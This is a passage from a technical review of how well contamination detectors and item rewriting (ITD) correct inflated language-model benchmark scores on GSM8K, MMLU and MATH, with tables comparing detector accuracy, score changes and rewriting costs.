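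This may not hold for other models or detectors. Chai and colleagues also used Min-K% Prob to filter the MMLU results of a deliberately contaminated model, and scores were still substantially inflated when much of the benchmark had leaked. They add that discarding items may leave a set of questions that is easier or harder than the full benchmark, and that the score is no longer comparable with published ones.

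The formula also takes accuracy on unleaked items as the clean score, so it ignores gains like Mistral's on unleaked TruthfulQA items.

### Detectors on comparable texts

A miss rate of 14% at a false-alarm rate of 10% is very good by current standards. Researchers usually use the term "membership tests" for procedures such as Min-K% Prob. They usually summarise the accuracy of these tests by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text has a higher detector score than a randomly chosen unseen one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

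Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detection and grouped their assumptions into eight types. For example, some detectors assume that a model assigns higher probabilities to texts it has seen, that it can continue them word for word, or that its output varies less on them. From earlier work and their own tests, they concluded that six of the eight assumptions can fail. The other two were hard to test because their requirements are very specific. One of the two is the assumption behind rewriting, that a model which has seen a benchmark will do much better on it than on a modified version. Chai and colleagues' contaminated models are a counterexample, because their scores dropped only slightly.

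In their own tests, Fu and colleagues drew seen and unseen texts from the same sources. On pretraining data, the average AUC of twelve detector variants was between 0.49 and 0.53 in the easiest and hardest cases they report, and none of the Min-K% variants scored above 0.54. Results on fine-tuning data varied much more. For one medical model, a detector based on the probability of the first 200 tokens had an AUC of 0.59 on one dataset and 0.99 on another.

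When the seen and unseen texts came from different sources, the AUC was high if the seen texts came from the more predictable source and fell below 0.5 if the unseen texts did. The detector was mostly measuring how predictable each source was.

This mismatch, known as distribution shift, probably explains many of the better results in earlier research. If the seen texts are old Wikipedia articles and the unseen ones are new, a program can separate them by the dates and names they mention. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point to "blind" methods that never query the model and still do far better than published membership tests on the same data. *CheckMIABench* avoids the problem by comparing texts from just before and just after a fixed point in a model's training, because both sets come from the same distribution.

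*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for these differences more directly. It used OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, and matched seen and unseen texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. It also excluded texts from the unseen set if 20% or more of their 13-word sequences occurred in the training data. A classifier that saw only the words of the texts could not tell the two sets apart (AUC between 0.48 and 0.52).

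On these matched texts, the best of 18 membership tests had an average AUC of 0.68. The best test that needs no labelled examples was one of the oldest and simplest. It compares how well the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.66, but only 0.57 on pretraining data. Its refinement, Min-K%++, averaged 0.56.

The next table converts AUCs into the terms used in the filtering formula. The calculation assumes that detector scores for seen and unseen items follow normal distributions with the same spread, that the false-alarm rate is 10%, and that half of the items leaked. Accuracy is again 50% on unseen items and 90% on seen ones, so the score without filtering is 70%.

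| AUC | Implied miss rate | Score after discarding flagged items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14% | 55.4% |
| 0.88 | 35% | 61.2% |
| 0.68 | 73% | 67.9% |
| 0.57 | 85% | 69.4% |

With a detector AUC of 0.68, filtering removes about two of the 20 points of inflation, and at 0.57 it removes almost none. On the same assumptions, the detector's error rates in Zhu and colleagues' experiment correspond to an AUC of about 0.97 for GSM8K and 0.83 for MMLU, so the detector's task there was much easier than detecting most pretraining data.

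GSM8K is an exception to the poor results. OLMo 2's developers used GSM8K's official training problems in a late stage of training, and the eight tests that were reasonably effective overall averaged an AUC of 0.88 at telling these problems from held-out ones. On OLMo 3, the five best tests scored between 0.95 and 1.00. Results were also good on worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, but no better than usual on mathematics from web pages and forums, with AUCs of about 0.6. Repetition does not explain the good results, because the MATH solutions appeared in the training data only about 1.5 times on average, less often than some texts that were harder to detect.

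"Near chance" is therefore a fair description of membership tests on ordinary pretraining text, but too pessimistic for purpose-built maths problems that enter late in training. This is fairly encouraging for using a detector on GSM8K, but the implications are less clear for MMLU, which Shi, Xiang and colleagues did not include.

### Judging the whole benchmark

Telling mild from severe contamination does not require a correct verdict on every item. A weak signal can become clear when an evaluator averages it over many items, and Shihab and colleagues give a rough formula for how many are necessary. For an 80% chance of detecting a leak, with a 5% chance of a false positive, it is

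number of items ≈ (2.49 / (α*e*))²

Here *e* is the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation on unseen items. If scores follow normal distributions, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an *e* of 0.66, and an evaluator would need about 1,400 items, slightly more than the 1,319 in GSM8K, to detect that a tenth of a benchmark had leaked. With an AUC of 0.57, the evaluator would need about 9,900 items, which only a benchmark as large as MMLU has. Halving the leaked share quadruples the number of items needed.

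Even these figures may be too optimistic. When Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on models they had trained on known texts, the sample sizes it gave failed in all nine cases. A slower method that simulates the test produced reliable ones. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator has clean items that match the benchmark. In an earlier part of the study, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and all six comparisons failed the study's check for distribution shift.

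In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) used 25 models to test three methods that judge whether a whole dataset is contaminated. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership tests to check whether the suspect texts look more familiar to the model than a reference set of unseen texts. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces the reference set with synthetic text. CoDeC puts another example from the dataset in front of each item and checks whether this lowers the model's confidence, which can be a sign that the model was trained on the dataset.

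Zarzecki and colleagues first tested these methods on small samples from the training and test portions of the Pile, the large text collection used to train the Pythia models. LLM Dataset Inference was correct in 28 of 32 cases, because the reference texts closely matched the suspect ones. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was correct in 12, probably because 2,000 texts were too few to generate realistic synthetic ones. CoDeC was correct in 16, because it flagged every training and test portion as contaminated.

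When Zarzecki and colleagues then tested the methods on the separate parts of real benchmarks, none could reliably identify which part a model had trained on. LLM Dataset Inference now wrongly flagged differences between the parts as signs of exposure. This is a serious weakness here, because a method that cannot distinguish training on GSM8K's official training problems from training on its test problems cannot separate in-domain fine-tuning from a leak.

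### Tests that ask for missing text

Some detectors hide part of an item and check whether the model can supply it. They don't need token probabilities, so an evaluator can use them on models that return only text. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied two methods to the same 513 MMLU questions. A web search found 13.8% online together with their answers, while a test in which six models had to restore a missing word or a missing wrong option flagged 72.5% on average.

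Neither figure comes with measured error rates, so the correction above cannot reconcile them. If 13.8% were the true share and the second test caught every seen item, a false-alarm rate of 68% would produce the 72.5%. The web search probably misses some exposure, but a false-alarm rate that high is plausible. In the MMLU question about boiling and freezing, for example, the options are increased or decreased temperature and increased or decreased atmospheric pressure, so anyone who sees three of them can supply the fourth. Reddy M and Karmakar compare their results with random guessing, which is too low a baseline when the rest of the question reveals the missing text. Results on questions that the models could not have seen would have been a better baseline.

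Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, made that comparison for a common test in which a model receives the first part of a problem and has to complete it. Anand gave seven open models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the words of each problem. The problems came from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. All seven models predate the 2026 AIME. Anand counted a completion as a match if it was exact or scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

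When models were given 60% of each AIME problem, none completed a problem exactly, and 2.1% of attempts met the looser criterion. When they were given 80%, 8.6% of attempts were exact matches. The rate was 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone, where every match must be a false alarm. AIME problems often end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete.

The number of missing words had a large effect on MATH-500 too. With 60% of the problem given, the looser criterion flagged Qwen2.5-7B on 31.5% of the problems that had at most eight words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. Anand had expected stock phrases to explain at least 30% of flags, but they explained only 21%. More often, the beginning of the particular problem made its ending easy to guess. Anand suggests requiring at least 15 missing words. With 60% given, a problem would then need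 at least 38 words, which would exclude short GSM8K problems like the one about the robe.

Anand also compared each model with models from other families. If those models can also complete a problem, it is probably predictable rather than memorised. Anand counted a flag as specific to a model only if the other families' median ROUGE-L score was below 0.5. With 60% of each problem given, this criterion reduced Qwen2.5-7B's flagged rate from 22.6% to 11.4%, and Olmo 3's from 8.0% to 1.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's reduced rate stayed between 10% and 12% for all three lengths of given text.

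This calibration seems useful for finding a leak that affected one developer, but it also removes flags on items that several model families have memorised. For an old public benchmark such as MMLU, which may have entered many training sets, it could make widespread contamination look like predictability.

The completion test also seems to miss contamination. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given 60% of the text. Anand found specific flags on only 1.6% of the problems for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of that model. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from the leaked problems without being able to recite them. Anand did not test this, and describes the result as consistent with a miss but not proof of one. Anand also cites studies that found later training can hide contamination from detectors.

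## What a second check on rewritten items adds

The last stage of ITD runs the detector again on the rewritten items. The evaluator then has three measurements: the flagged rate before rewriting, the rewriting drop, and the flagged rate after rewriting. Zhu and colleagues use the third to identify models whose small drop comes from heavy training on similar material, because the rewritten items should still be flagged for such models.

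Zhu and colleagues do not say how to read every combination of results. The table extends their reasoning to four patterns and gives another possible cause for each.

| Flags before | Drop | Flags after | Reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Small | Few | Mild contamination | The detector misses most of the exposure |
| Many | Large | Few | Verbatim memorisation | The rewrites are harder and their wording is less predictable |
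| Many | Small | Many | Familiarity that survives rewriting | A clean model, with false alarms on predictable questions |
| Many | Small | Few | Real learning, or memory for meaning that the detector misses | A clean model, with false alarms that stop when the wording changes |

The last pattern is hard to interpret because it can arise in two ways. A model that learned a method from the leaked items can solve the rewritten versions without remembering any answers, and its score then reasonably predicts how it will do on new questions. A model that remembers answers by the meaning of the question also keeps its score, but it may fail on new questions. A detector that responds only to wording stops flagging the items in both cases.

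Some cases fall in between. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* uses the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. A model with such gains has learned more than individual answers, but less than the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The second pattern is also less certain than it looks, because part of a large drop may come from the sensitivity to wording that *Same Question, Different Answers* describes.

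### Flagged rates after rewriting

The next table applies this scheme to Zhu and colleagues' results. The Llama 2 rows are for seen items only.

| Model and benchmark | Flagged before | Drop with ITD (points) | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.7% | 9.2 | 0.3% |
| Llama 2, MMLU sample | 79.4% | 16.6 | 21.2% |
| Phi-3, GSM8K | 52.8% | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Phi-3, MMLU sample | 53.2% | 4.9 | 15.9% |
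| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0% |
| Mistral, MMLU sample | 53.4% | 2.8 | 13.1% |

Llama 2 roughly fits the pattern for verbatim memorisation, as expected. Mistral's GSM8K result looks like mild contamination, although Zhu and colleagues worry that the detector missed something. The other three results are closest to the troublesome pattern, with many flags before rewriting, a small drop and far fewer flags afterwards.

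How close they are depends on what counts as a small drop, which nobody has defined. ITD rewrote only about half of the items in these three cases. On the rewritten items alone, Phi-3 lost about 8 points on GSM8K and 9 on MMLU, and Mistral lost about 5 on MMLU.

None of the six results shows many flags both before and after rewriting, the pattern the second check is meant to find. Zhu and colleagues also did not test a model they knew had trained heavily on similar material, so their claim that the detector would keep flagging such a model's items is untested.

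The GSM8K result for Llama 2 is a reason to doubt the claim. The model scored about 10 points higher on seen problems than on unseen ones, and it kept that advantage even when Zhu and colleagues rewrote every seen problem. The second check did not pick this up. After rewriting, the detector flagged only 0.3% of the seen problems, or about two out of 660, which would suggest that almost none were still familiar to the model.

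The detector flagged 21.2% of the MMLU questions after rewriting, but this does not by itself show that any were still contaminated, because the detector also flagged 29.8% of the MMLU questions that Zhu and colleagues had held out.

It does not show that the rewritten questions are clean either, because they had up to three chances to pass and the held-out questions had only one. If every rewrite had an independent 29.8% chance of a false alarm, only about 2% of the sample would still be flagged after three rewrites. The actual figure is ten times higher, so the remaining flags are not independent false alarms. Some questions may stay predictable in any wording, or the model may still recognise them.

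Knowing how often the detector flags the same rewrites for a clean model would help decide between these explanations. To check the difficulty of the rewritten items, Zhu and colleagues ran Llama 2 on them before training it, but they report only its accuracy. The same runs could have supplied detector scores. If the detector also flagged about 20% of the rewrites before training, we could infer nothing about the training from the remaining flags.

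### Rewriting until the detector passes

For all three models, the flagged rate and accuracy both fell most with the first rewrite, then more slowly, and then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that repeated rewriting makes contaminated items reliable.

ITD stops rewriting an item as soon as the detector passes it, so the flagged rate would fall even if rewriting had no effect on the model's memory. Some of the versions that pass are unfamiliar to the model, and others are familiar versions that the detector misses.

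Suppose a model has memorised 100 items so well that it recognises every rewrite, and the detector flags a familiar rewrite 60% of the time. If the detector's misses are independent, it flags 60 items after the first rewrite, 36 after the second and 22 after the third. The flagged rate has fallen by more than three quarters, although the model's memorisation hasn't changed.

Real misses are probably not independent, and the levelling off suggests that some items stay flagged however GPT-4 words them. Still, the final flagged rate is a poor measure of remaining contamination, because the same detector decided when to stop rewriting, and repeated attempts can lower the rate without removing contamination.

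The fall in accuracy is better evidence that rewriting interfered with memory, because the detector's verdict does not depend on whether the model answers correctly. Zhu and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed high on some GSM8K items still flagged after the first rewrite, which suggests that the second check detects something relevant. Another explanation is that predictable problems tend to be easy.

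Repeated rewriting may also make questions harder. Min-K% Prob is calculated from the least likely tokens, so a rewrite can pass because it contains a few surprising words. Zhu and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to avoid uncommon words, but their loop favours rewrites that contain them. In one of their examples, an MMLU question asks how a teacher should deal with Kerry, a hostile pupil, and one option is to keep Kerry out of play or recess. In the third version, that option is "Bar Kerry from leisure intervals as retribution for her adverse behavior". A model could lose points because of such wording even if it hadn't memorised anything.

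An evaluator could avoid most of the selection problem by reporting the flagged rate for the first rewrite of every item, including items that passed the first check. The evaluator could also use one detector to decide when to stop rewriting and another to assess the final versions, but this helps only if the two detectors tend to miss different items.

### Familiar wording and familiar content

The second check also works only if a detector of familiar wording can detect familiar content in new wording. Zhu and colleagues' calibration makes this less likely, because its "unseen" texts were themselves rewritten test items. If the original questions had leaked earlier, the calibration counted these texts as unseen even though their content was already familiar to the model, and so favoured thresholds that do not flag such texts.

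Tu and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on both kinds of familiarity, using LLaMA2 models they had fine-tuned on half of the GSM8K test or on GPT-4's paraphrases of it. They ran the same problems through a contaminated model and a clean one, whereas earlier AUC figures compared seen and unseen texts within one model. Their AUROC (another name for the AUC) is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen score from the contaminated model is higher than a randomly chosen one from the clean model, so guessing gives 50.

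| Problems in the test | Model trained on originals | Model trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 91.7 | 34.3 |
| Paraphrases | 14.7 | 93.8 |
| Unused half of GSM8K | 56.8 | 13.6 |
| GSM-hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 79.8 | 15.1 |

The detector works well when the test wording matches the training wording but fails on paraphrases. A value below 50 means the ranking is reversed. At 14.7, the detector usually rated the paraphrases as less familiar for the model trained on the originals than for the model trained on neither version. This may be because training on one exact wording lowers the probability the model assigns to other wordings, though Tu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

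Someone who knew that the ranking was reversed could flip the verdicts and be right 85% of the time. But an evaluator does not know whether a model trained on the test's wording or on different wording, and flipping the verdicts would make the detector unreliable for exact copies.

The clearest case of the detector missing an accuracy gain is the model trained on paraphrases. Its accuracy on the original problems was 12 or 25 points higher than the clean model's, depending on the dose, but the detector's AUROC on those problems was 34.3, which is worse than chance.

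ITD's second check applies a fixed threshold to one model, so these values are not its error rates. They also come from comparing against a single clean model, so any general difference between the two models affects every row.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with a much larger set of models in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They fine-tuned 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on news articles and randomly varied which articles each copy was trained on. They set detection thresholds that would flag 5% of unseen articles if the training data contained nothing similar.

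When the training data contained a near-duplicate of an unseen article, Min-K% Prob flagged the article 97% of the time. A simpler detector based on loss flagged 98% in a repeat of the main experiment, but only 10% when the training data contained only paraphrases that shared almost no five-token sequences with the article. So the detectors mostly responded to shared wording. Many of GPT-4's rewrites are probably more like the paraphrases than the near-duplicates. For example, the question about boiling and freezing shares no five-word sequence with its rewritten version.

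However, Liu and colleagues also found that heavier training can make familiar meaning detectable. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for several epochs on another set of news texts, some of them only in paraphrased form. They could then tell whether a text's paraphrases had been in the training data with an AUC of 0.89. This is encouraging for the second check, which has to detect heavy training on similar material. It's unclear why Tu and colleagues found a reversed ranking, but the two studies differ in models, texts and amounts of training.

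Another apparent exception is PETAL, a detector that does not need token probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that paraphrasing the texts in WikiMIA barely reduced PETAL's accuracy. But WikiMIA takes its seen texts from Wikipedia pages about older events and its unseen texts from pages about newer ones. Braun separated the two groups with about 86% accuracy without querying the model under test. Paraphrasing a text does not change which event it describes, so PETAL's stable result may have little to do with memory.

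A further complication is that GPT-4 wrote the rewrites. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) argues that membership tests such as Min-K% Prob use the same probability cues as programs that detect machine-written text. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) supports this with experiments in which a machine-text detector outperformed the best membership tests at identifying training data.

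A detector could flag a rewrite because a machine wrote it. Zhu and colleagues' calibration should reduce this problem, since both of its groups are GPT-4 rewrites. But the first check applies the same thresholds to questions that people wrote, so the error rates may differ before and after rewriting. Part of the change in the flagged rate could then come from the switch from human to machine writing.

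### Detectors for paraphrased exposure

Some newer detectors use a model's internal states, which might reflect a question's meaning more than its exact wording. Evaluators can use these detectors only on models whose internals they can inspect.

Tu and colleagues designed DICE to detect fine-tuning on benchmark-like material, including paraphrases. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. DICE works as follows:

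1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on benchmark items and another on unrelated data.
2. Run each benchmark item through both copies, and find the layer at which the hidden states of the item's last token differ most.
3. Choose the layer that comes first for the largest number of items. This was layer 29, 30 or 31 in the three settings they tried, close to the model's output.
4. Train a small neural network to tell from the hidden states at that layer whether they come from the contaminated or the clean copy.

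The AUROC was between 99.4 and 100.0 for every combination in the table above, including the paraphrases on which Min-K% Prob scored 14.7. The classifier was trained only on the original problems and on a model contaminated with them, so it generalised to both new wording and a new contaminated model.

However, DICE scored 99.9 on the unused half of GSM8K, which the contaminated model had never seen in any form. It was therefore detecting that the model was contaminated, not which items the model had seen. This makes it unsuitable for choosing which items to rewrite. It could still help an evaluator interpret a small drop, which requires knowing whether the model has trained heavily on similar material.

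DICE does not flag every problem given to a contaminated model. For a model fine-tuned on GSM8K items, it gave every GSM8K problem a contamination probability above 0.5 but most MATH problems a probability below 0.5. Tu and colleagues did not test a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's official training problems. DICE might well flag that model too, in which case it could not distinguish ordinary training from a leak.

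The DICE paper also compares the detector's scores with the accuracy of 11 LLaMA2 models on four benchmarks. The scores accounted for 61% to 75% of the variation in accuracy, and the relationship also held on benchmarks unlike GSM8K. The paper presents this as an advantage because DICE can predict performance without generating answers. But scores that track accuracy this closely may partly measure mathematical ability, so DICE could flag a good model as contaminated.

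The main practical obstacle is the need for known contaminated and clean copies of the same base model. An evaluator can make a contaminated copy of an open model by fine-tuning it on the benchmark. A clean copy is harder to get if the pretraining data may already have included the benchmark.

LogitTrace, the detector by He and colleagues that looks for answers forming in unusually early layers, does not need a clean copy. It uses the probabilities of the ten digits at each layer, how concentrated they are, and how they change from one layer to the next.

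Across four models, LogitTrace flagged 56% to 93% of the rephrased contaminated problems and 2% to 13% of the rephrased clean ones. He and colleagues counted a problem as contaminated if the model could complete its original text word for word. LogitTrace may therefore do worse on problems that a model has memorised less exactly, which are probably common.

Their fine-tuning experiment gives some idea of how much LogitTrace misses. After 32 epochs, a Llama 3.1 model could complete 78.5% of the target problems exactly, but LogitTrace flagged only 45.1%. It therefore missed at least a third of the target problems even though the model could complete them. The training text seems to have contained the problems without their answers, which might explain why the answers did not always form earlier.

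An early answer may also mean that a question is easy. When He and colleagues applied LogitTrace to MMLU's mathematics questions, it labelled 94.9% of them as seen, and the model's accuracy on these was 33 points higher than on the rest. Widespread contamination could explain this, but so could a detector that flags easy questions. He and colleagues had no labels to distinguish the two explanations, and they describe the verdicts as diagnostic evidence, not proof of exposure. The method also works only on numerical answers, so it would suit GSM8K but not most of MMLU.

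Braun's method, Residual-Stream Contamination Probing, tests a whole set of items at once. It uses a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish the suspect items from reference items that the model was not trained on. The classifier uses hidden states from before the answer appears, so it cannot just detect whether the model assigns the correct answer a high probability. Accuracy can vary between layers merely because the two sets of texts differ, so the method estimates this variation from additional unseen items and subtracts it.

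The reference items must be so similar to the suspect ones that nobody could tell from the text alone which set an item came from, and there must be twice as many of them. Few benchmarks come with such a set, and Braun says the lack of one is the obstacle to using the method on MMLU.

Braun tested the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had deliberately put items from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, into its training data. He ran four tests, using two ways of reading the items on each of two versions of the model, one trained on 7 copies of each item and the other on 50. Only one test was significant (*p* = 0.0075), for the version with 7 copies. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimated variation between layers raised that *p*-value to 0.0745, so the method failed to detect contamination in either version, even on exact copies.

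Braun has planned a test on paraphrases but has not yet run it, and the paper's paraphrase figures are invented to illustrate the format. A second check with this method would also need a reference set of comparable unseen items, rewritten in the same way. Otherwise, the classifier could tell the two sets apart by GPT-4's style.

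## What rewriting costs, and when a detector saves it

The simplest alternative to a detector is to treat every item as leaked and rewrite the whole benchmark. This flag-everything rule misses no leaked items and can give every model the same test, but it requires more rewrites and changes items that never leaked. Whether a detector is worth using depends on how serious these two drawbacks are.

### Scores under both rules

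Zhu and colleagues tried both rules. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the Llama 2 rows cover only the items they had deliberately leaked to the model.

| Model and benchmark | Original items | With the detector | Everything rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, GSM8K | 79.8 | 75.6 | 73.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 41.7 | 41.4 | 39.7 |
| Phi-3, MMLU sample | 73.3 | 68.4 | 61.8 |
| Mistral, MMLU sample | 76.8 | 74.0 | 66.7 |
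| Contaminated Llama 2, GSM8K | 40.1 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| Contaminated Llama 2, MMLU sample | 87.5 | 70.9 | 61.3 |

Rewriting everything lowered the score more in all six cases. For Llama 2, this brought the result closer to the clean score, since it scored only 18.6% on unseen GSM8K problems and 53.6% on unseen MMLU questions. Nobody knows the clean scores for Phi-3 and Mistral, so the lower figures could be closer to them or already below them.

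Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to rewriting. The detector flagged about one GSM8K problem for Mistral, and rewriting one problem can change the score by at most 0.08 points. The reported score fell by 0.3 points, or about four problems. The rest of the drop must come from differences between runs or a reporting error.

### Why a larger fall can be less accurate

The flag-everything rule rewrites the leaked items that the detector misses, which makes the score more accurate. But because no item passes the check, the rule also rewrites every item three times, the limit, including items that the detector would have passed after one rewrite. Either effect can cause the extra fall in the score.

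A rough calculation helps to separate them. It assumes that the whole extra fall came from items the detector did not flag. The table compares the points of accuracy the model would have lost on those items with the points it lost on the flagged items when the evaluator used the detector.

| Model and benchmark | Loss on flagged items | Implied loss on unflagged items |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, GSM8K | 8.0 | 5.5 |
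| Contaminated Llama 2, GSM8K | 14.7 | 5.6 |
| Phi-3, MMLU sample | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU sample | 5.2 | 15.7 |
| Contaminated Llama 2, MMLU sample | 20.9 | 46.6 |

On GSM8K, the flagged items lose more, as expected if the detector finds memorised problems. On MMLU, the unflagged items lose more. Llama 2 would have lost 47 points on them, more than the 42 points the leak had added on average. It seems more likely that rewriting questions a second and third time after they had already passed caused part of the fall, perhaps by making the wording stranger.

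The difficulty check does not rule this out. Llama 2 lost only 1.7 points on the MMLU sample before its training, but Zhu and colleagues tested it on the versions the detector had selected. They did not report how an uncontaminated model scores when every question has been rewritten three times.

Opoku and Banahene tested Phi-3-mini on 200 GSM8K problems and two new versions of each. A language model wrote the new versions under rules similar to those of Zhu and colleagues, and a script checked that the numbers and answers had stayed the same. The model scored 82.0% on the originals and 80.3% on the new versions, a fall of 1.8 points before rounding, with a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points. By comparison, the fall in Zhu and colleagues' test was 6.8 points when every problem was rewritten.

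Even the 1.8-point fall may have had little to do with memorisation. The test stopped each answer after 320 tokens, which cut off 11% of Phi-3's answers. The fall disappeared when the limit was raised to 768 tokens, with Phi-3 scoring 87.5% on the originals and 87.8% on the rewritten versions. The longer limit had a much larger effect on Qwen2.5-7B, whose score on the originals rose from 71% to 93%.

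This comparison does not prove that the 6.8-point fall is an error, because the two teams used slightly different versions of Phi-3-mini and different prompts. Opoku and Banahene's rewrites also kept the original units, which might have made the problems easier for a model to recognise. But if careful rewriting can remove the fall, its size depends heavily on who does the rewriting.

### Wrong answers in the rewritten test

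A rewrite can also leave a problem with the wrong reference answer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, checked rewrites made by several methods, including ITD. Nearly all of the ITD problems were clear and solvable, but the reference answer was correct for only 89.1% of them on GSM8K and 81.2% on MATH. On MATH, the figure fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to between 75% and 80% for the hardest.

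The GSM8K figure is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues also report that 81.1% of ITD's answers were correct on a subset containing 88.3% of the problems. The errors in that subset would make at least 16.7% of all answers wrong, but the full-set result implies that only 10.9% were. They may have made new rewrites for the subset, which could explain the difference.

With an error rate of 10.9%, a model that solves 79.8% of the problems would lose about 8.7 points without having memorised anything, because the test would mark some of its correct answers as wrong. Phi-3 lost less than that in total, so the rewrites that Zhu and colleagues used probably had a lower error rate, as their manual check also suggests.

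A detector limits this kind of damage because only the items it flags are rewritten. With a tenth of rewrites faulty, Mistral's GSM8K score would fall by about four points if every item were rewritten, but would hardly change with the detector.

### Counting the rewrites

Let *N* be the number of items, and let *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>3</sub> be the shares of all items that the detector flags before the first, second and third rewrite. The number of rewrites is

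rewrites with the detector = *N*(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + *f*<sub>3</sub>)

The flag-everything rule sets all three shares to 1, so GSM8K needs 3 × 1,319 = 3,957 rewrites.

For Phi-3, the detector flagged 52.8% of the problems (about 696) at the start and 14.9% (about 197) at the end. If the rate fell to its final level after the first rewrite, the total number of rewrites was about 696 + 197 + 197 = 1,090. If it stayed at 52.8% until the last rewrite, the total was about 2,090. The lower end is more likely, because the flagged rate fell most with the first rewrite. These limits assume that the flagged rates are shares of the whole set and never rise between rounds.

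| Model and benchmark | With the detector | One rewrite per item | Three rewrites per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, GSM8K | 1,090–2,090 | 1,319 | 3,957 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 1–3 | 1,319 | 3,957 |
| Phi-3, MMLU sample | 720–1,360 | 850 | 2,550 |
| Mistral, MMLU sample | 680–1,360 | 850 | 2,550 |

Compared with rewriting every item three times, using the detector saves an evaluator of Phi-3 between 47% and 72% of the rewrites on GSM8K. This comparison overstates the saving, because an evaluator without a detector can't tell that a rewrite is still familiar to the model and so has little reason to keep rewriting. Compared with one rewrite per item, the detector saves at most 17% for Phi-3 and may require more rewrites. The saving is large in both comparisons only for Mistral on GSM8K, where the detector flags almost nothing.

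Zhu and colleagues do not explain how they estimated about 300% more overhead for the contaminated Llama 2. The formula above gives an increase of 59% to 374% on GSM8K, so 300% is possible if most problems passed after one rewrite. On the MMLU sample, the increase was at most about 146%, because the detector flagged so many questions that its own procedure had a high overhead.

### What the rewrites cost

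Zhu and colleagues give no price for a rewrite, but at an illustrative ten cents per call, rewriting all of GSM8K three times would cost about $396, and the detector would save between $187 and $287 for Phi-3. With or without a detector, rewriting would be cheap compared with creating some benchmarks. Sun and colleagues report that GPQA, a benchmark of 448 expert-written science questions, cost more than $120,000, or about $270 per question. They also report a budget of $500,000 for the questions in another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam.

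The detector also takes little compute to run, because it passes each question through the model once without generating an answer. For Phi-3, this meant 1,319 passes for the first check and one more for each rewrite.

Calibrating the detector takes more work, because each model and benchmark needs its own threshold. An evaluator can reuse the calibration rewrites for other models but has to repeat the fine-tuning, which takes more computing power for larger models. Zhu and colleagues did all of this for Mistral on GSM8K and found one suspicious problem.

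Checking the rewrites may be the most expensive part. If a person needs three minutes per item, checking one final version of every GSM8K problem takes 66 hours, while checking only the 696 problems flagged for Phi-3 takes 35. At $30 an hour, the detector would save about $930, several times what it saves on rewriting.

*RePro* replaces most of the human checking with formal proof. A language model changes the numbers, structure or story of a problem and checks that the new problem makes sense. Another model translates it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and a third tries to prove the answer. The procedure keeps the item only if Lean accepts the proof and the proved answer matches the question. A language model compares the Lean version with the English one, so there is no formal guarantee that they mean the same thing.

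Zhou and colleagues report that all retained items had correct answers, but the method could not retain every item. It covered 76.2% of the GSM8K problems with one proof attempt per candidate and 88.3% with three. Coverage on MATH was only 59.2% with three attempts, and was lowest for the hardest problems. Using Qwen3-8B, a much smaller rewriting model, cut GSM8K coverage to 58.9%, so a cheaper rewriter can leave the evaluator with a smaller test.

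A rewritten problem with a correct answer may still differ in difficulty from the original. Some models scored higher on the rewritten MATH problems than on the originals, often because the new versions stated the conditions more clearly or depended less on diagrams.

### A changed test

Sun and colleagues' two measures show how much rewriting alters a test. Let *R*(*M*, *D*) be a list of ones and zeros recording which items in benchmark *D* a clean model *M* answers correctly. *D*<sup>S</sup> is the benchmark after rewriting, and *M*<sup>D</sup> is the model after training on the original items. *H* is the share of positions at which two lists differ. Then

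fidelity = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *D*<sup>S</sup>))

resistance = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*<sup>S</sup>), *R*(*M*<sup>D</sup>, *D*<sup>S</sup>))

Suppose a clean model answers only questions 1 and 2 correctly on a five-question test, and only questions 4 and 5 correctly after the test is rewritten. Its accuracy is 40% both times, but four of the five results have changed, so fidelity is 0.2.

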